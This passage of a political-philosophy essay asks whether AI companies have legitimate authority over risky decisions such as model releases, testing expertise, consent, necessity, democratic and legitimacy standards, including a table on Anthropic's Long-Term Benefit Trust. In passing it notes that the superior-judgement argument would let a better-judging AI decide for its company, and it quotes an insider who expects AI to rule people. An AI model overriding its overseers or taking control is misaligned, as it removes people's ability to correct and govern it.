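But Raz never held that knowledge alone gives anyone authority. In his account, an expert's orders must help the subject act on reasons she already has. He also accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. For example, the pharmacist may overrule the woman about ibuprofen but not about whom she marries.

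With those limits, Raz's theory gives an AI company some authority, though not much. If Anthropic warns a hospital not to connect a certain model to its patient records, the hospital should probably listen, because Anthropic knows more about the model. But people can have opposing reasons about when a model should be released. A man of thirty with an incurable disease may have good reason to want the most capable medical model as soon as possible, despite the risks, while a healthy mother of three may have equally good reason to want another year of testing. Anthropic has to pick a single date, which could serve one person's reasons but not both. It might therefore have authority over the man but not over the mother for the same decision.

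The argument that superior judgement gives a company the right to decide for people also implies that an AI with better judgement than the company would have the right to decide for the company. People who use the argument may not want to accept this. Mills reported similar reasoning from inside Anthropic. Amodei rejects it for AI, so he would need a special reason to accept it for an AI company.

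### Consent from the people a company deals with

Shareholders bought stock with disclosed voting rights, employees signed contracts, and users accepted terms of service. These agreements are enough to settle most disputes between a company and the people who accepted them.

Terms of service don't settle disputes with people who never accepted them. A patient whose hospital loses its records to hackers using a new model may never have used a chatbot. Even the users agreed only to use a product. Someone reading the terms for a program that edits emails wouldn't think she was voting on how much risk the world should take from engineered viruses.

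Buchanan and Keohane add that consent must be reasonably voluntary to make power legitimate. A poor democracy that joins the World Trade Organization (WTO) has formally agreed to its rules, but it would suffer badly by staying out. A translator whose agency tells her to use Claude or find other work has a similarly limited choice about accepting Anthropic's terms.

A common defense of companies' authority is that unhappy customers can leave, so companies have to listen to them. This pressure works well for prices and tolerably for privacy, but badly for catastrophic risk. If a worried customer cancels her ChatGPT subscription, OpenAI loses little revenue and she is in as much danger as before.

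### Necessity

Sometimes somebody has to act even though nobody has the authority to. If two lorries collide at a junction and the traffic lights go out, a passer-by might start directing cars. No one appointed him, but the drivers have good reason to follow his signals, because the alternative is another collision. A company might say it is in his position because it has a dangerous model, doing nothing is also a decision, and no public body is ready to decide what to do with the model.

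Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution falling short of their standards might still count as legitimate if no workable alternative exists, having no institution at all would be bad enough, and the institution has the resources and the will to correct its faults. This is probably the best argument the companies have.

The passer-by's claim has limits, though. He has to stop when the police arrive. His claim would be weaker if he had caused the crash, and he would have hardly any if he had been keeping the police away. AI companies did a lot to cause the situation in which somebody now has to decide. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed person at a large AI company who was helping to build superintelligence and expected AI to end up ruling people. He said this wasn't the outcome he preferred, but that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point".

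Ball thinks many people in the industry feel the same way. In a lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said they agree that machines will replace people as the driving force in society because they think it inevitable, not necessarily because they think it good. He urged his audience to reject the idea, and OpenAI later published the lecture, as his own view, under the title *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Their prediction is a poor excuse for helping to bring about this outcome, since the outcome depends partly on what they do next.

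A company can fairly reply that it could stop only itself. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only a few days. On this argument, if others will build these models anyway, a careful company should be among them. That may be a good reason to stay in the race. It gives the company a claim to decide about its own models for now, and an obligation to help public bodies take over. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards, and both he and Amodei have asked for legislation, which counts in their favour. But public bodies already play a larger role than this argument implies. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and each such law leaves fewer decisions that companies can claim they must make themselves.

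### The people whom a decision affects

Many theorists of democracy would say that all five arguments rely on the wrong people. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), held that everyone whom a decision might affect should have a vote on it, at least through representatives. The word "might" matters because we can't say whom a decision affects until we know the options, and the people who decide can change the options. If a committee considers only where to build a power station, the people near the proposed sites seem to be the ones affected, but the decision might affect more people if the committee could also have considered not building one. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

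The all-affected principle has some well-known difficulties. In an example from the Australian National University's *Thesis Proposal Review*, Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's proposal of marriage. Mary's answer affects Sherlock, but he obviously gets no say in it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's broad reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but that it defeats the original purpose of working out who belongs in a particular democracy. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin says the principle settles who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, but leaves open which matters those are. So the principle can't show by itself that the release of an AI model should go to a vote.

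Defenders can narrow the all-affected principle. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* ties the right to inclusion to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Avoiding death in an epidemic is surely such an interest, but Sherlock's £500 is not. Defenders can also accept forms of influence weaker than a vote. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, mention examples such as a right to speak at a public meeting or a rule that decision-makers must review how their choices affect others. They note that most of their fellow contributors apply the principle to companies as well as governments. They also suggest using it modestly, as a warning that something may be wrong and should be investigated when a decision damages the important interests of people who have no influence over it.

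In *The Privatized State* (2020), Chiara Cordelli objects to private rule, using the example of governments that hand public work such as prisons and welfare to private organisations. Suppose a charity runs a welfare office honestly and efficiently, and decides fairly who qualifies for help. Cordelli thinks something is still wrong, because the claimants' entitlements depend on the will of a private body that cannot speak in the name of everyone. She draws on Immanuel Kant, for whom people are free only if nobody else's private will settles what they are entitled to. Claimants would depend on the charity's will whatever its motives, and the objection applies however many people are affected.

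An AI company can object that no government delegated a public function to it, as governments do with private prisons. Most of what it does is ordinary business, and Cordelli's argument would be too broad if it applied to every firm that other people rely on. The argument fits better where a company settles a question that looks public. When Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos to repair their software first, it rationed protection against attack, much as a government does when it decides which towns get flood defences. On Cordelli's view, even if Anthropic chose well, the hospitals and businesses further down the list had a complaint, because they had to depend on its judgement.

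### Testing Anthropic's trustees against a standard short of democracy

There is no worldwide vote, and many governments that might represent people don't let those people vote. Buchanan and Keohane therefore looked for standards that an institution could meet without global democracy. They had in mind bodies set up by governments, such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund. Keohane later adapted the standards for places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, so they can be applied beyond those bodies.

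Legitimacy here means a right to rule. People subject to a legitimate institution have a reason to follow its rules even when they disagree with one, as members of a chess club have a reason to accept a time limit they would have voted against. The table applies the standards to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the part of either company's structure that comes closest to an independent guardian of everyone's interests.

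| Standard | What it requires | The Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Democracies that respect rights keep agreeing to the institution | Not met. Delaware law permits such trusts, but no government has endorsed this one's role |
| Minimal moral acceptability | It doesn't persist in violating basic human rights | Met, as far as anyone knows |
| Comparative benefit | It does more good than any feasible alternative | Unproven. There is no public case of the trustees changing a decision |
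| Integrity | Its conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures | Doubtful. Its appointees lost their board majority in May 2026 and still lacked it in October |
| Accountability | Someone has standards, information and sanctions to use against it | Met only for insiders. The company and some shareholders can enforce the Trust |
| Revisable terms | Outsiders can contest whom it answers to, and for what | Not met. The power to change the terms lies with the trustees, the company and its shareholders |
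| Broad transparency | It justifies important decisions publicly, in time for critics to respond | Mostly not met. The trustees publish about two pages a year |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent groups gather, check and explain information about it | Partly met. Journalists and researchers try, with little to go on |

Buchanan and Keohane treat moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity as standards that strengthen an institution's claim to legitimacy the more of them it meets, and the more fully. The Trust does best on moral acceptability, the least demanding of the three. It may also do well on comparative benefit, since a board that answers partly to disinterested trustees is probably better for outsiders than one that answers only to investors. But the Trust must also be compared with other feasible arrangements, such as the same Trust with a duty to publish its reasons.

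Secrecy weakens the trustees' claim to authority the most. Even when outsiders can't easily tell whether trustees are doing any good, they can see whether the trustees allow scrutiny. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to buying a used car. If the seller won't let a mechanic examine it, the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong. Similarly, an institution that persistently withholds the information people need to judge it creates a presumption that it is illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane accept that secrecy is sometimes justified, but the need to keep a model's dangerous abilities secret doesn't explain why the trustees publish hardly any account of their decisions.

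The argument about accountability has a parallel in the World Bank, which answers to the governments that fund it. Buchanan and Keohane think this accountability may help preserve the Bank's defects. Making Anthropic's trustees more accountable to shareholders could similarly make them worse at protecting everyone else's interests.

A defender of the Trust could say that comparing it to the WTO is unfair, because the WTO makes rules for countries and the trustees make no rules for anybody outside Anthropic. They only choose directors, which a company can do without any democracy's consent. This is a good point, but if the Trust is only a way of choosing directors, even an excellent one, Anthropic can't offer it as a reason for outsiders to accept the directors' decisions about their safety.

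### Freedom to do lawful things

The same defence can cover everything the companies do. On this view, they claim only the freedom every business has to do whatever the law doesn't forbid. They don't claim authority over anyone, so there is nothing to justify.

The defence is strong because people could do almost nothing if they needed authority for every action that affected others. A baker who opens across the road from another baker may ruin him, and a novelist may change how a generation thinks about marriage, but neither gives orders or needs permission. In Hohfeld's terms, each has a liberty, which means only that they owe no one a duty not to act. OpenAI also gives no orders to a farmer in Peru, so he can't disobey it. On this view, when Amodei was asked who elected him, "No one" was the right answer for a businessman to give.

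It also explains why companies need so little justification for withholding a model or refusing a particular use. Anthropic was free to limit who could buy Mythos and to refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance. The objection that a company with a uniquely useful model has a duty to supply it relies on what Buchanan and Keohane call "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to an institution just because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job.

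It is harder to defend releasing a dangerous model by saying that the company was free to do it. Fung and Gray take a case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from a gun in Texas. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. The billionaire issues no orders and claims no authority, and neither Texas nor the federal government stops him. His freedom to act seems a weak defense to someone in another country who lost their house in a storm and had no part in making Texan law.

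Unlike the billionaire, who sets out to change everybody's weather, AI companies sell a useful product whose worst effects would come from accidents or other people's crimes. They impose a risk, but people impose risks on one another all the time. Driving to the shops, for example, slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way.

Some invented numbers show how strong this reply is. Suppose releasing a model has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100. Averaged over eight billion people, each person's chance of dying is about one in 80 million, roughly the risk of driving one mile in the United States. If the model also speeds up medical progress, it could easily save more than 100 lives. On these figures, nearly everyone might be better off if the company released it.

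But driving is acceptable partly because of arrangements that AI companies mostly lack. Public officials set the speed limit and test the drivers. Most people who bear the risk also drive, or eat food that arrives by road. And drivers carry insurance that compensates the people they injure. American regulators often value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, a million deaths would come to over $10 trillion, more than six times what Anthropic was worth when it listed its shares. The company couldn't pay, and its shareholders could lose no more than their shares. The usual rule that people may put others at risk if they compensate them afterwards therefore can't work for harm on that scale.

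Another objection is that the company estimates the risk itself. If the chance of an attack were one in 100, the expected deaths would rise from 100 to 10,000, and outsiders could not readily tell which figure was right. Letting the company act on its own estimate is like letting a driver set his own speed limit based on how dangerous he thinks he is.

Requiring everyone to agree would be too strict, because somebody would always refuse and then no one could build an airport. Aircraft fly every day over people who never consented to them, and few of those people think the airlines are wronging them. These flights are acceptable because a public regulator has decided how safe an aircraft must be and can ground one that falls short. Foreigners on the ground have less say than citizens, but their own governments can refuse the airline permission to fly over them. No government can keep out a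 virus that way.

AI companies can justify most of what they do by appealing to their freedom, but not the decisions that worry people most. They have no authority to make those decisions without public permission, which in most places no one is yet in a position to give. The appeal to freedom is also hard to reconcile with a company's claim to be a steward of humanity's future, because a steward can't treat its decisions about that future as a private matter, and merely exercising its freedom gives a company no special standing to be one.

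### What the public thinks

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, about six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The sample was good, drawn from a panel that Pew recruits at random, but the answers are more than two years old.

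Later polls mostly concern policy. In the one Austin cited, majorities of Americans wanted immediate regulation and a pause. Castro reported a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% opposed building a data centre in their community and 14% were comfortable with one nearby, and she found broad support for more oversight in newer polling. A person may oppose a data centre because of her electricity bill, so that figure is weak evidence of who people think should control AI. Support for more regulation also doesn't show whether people would prefer Congress, a panel of scientists or an international agency to make the final decision on a model. A useful survey would describe a particular decision, name several bodies that could make it, and ask people in many countries which one should.

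Even a perfect survey would measure only whether people accept a company's authority. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between having the right to rule and being widely believed to have it. People may accept a company's decisions because they like its products, have never heard of the risks, or can't imagine an alternative. Even if 90% of the world trusted Anthropic, that trust alone would not entitle it to risk the lives of the other 10%. People may also distrust an institution that does have the right to rule. Congress, for example, has the right to pass laws even though many Americans dislike it.

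Acceptance matters in practice because institutions that people think illegitimate struggle to get cooperation. Widespread distrust is also a good reason to look for its cause. But a company could gain acceptance through advertising, so acceptance alone doesn't show that its authority is legitimate.
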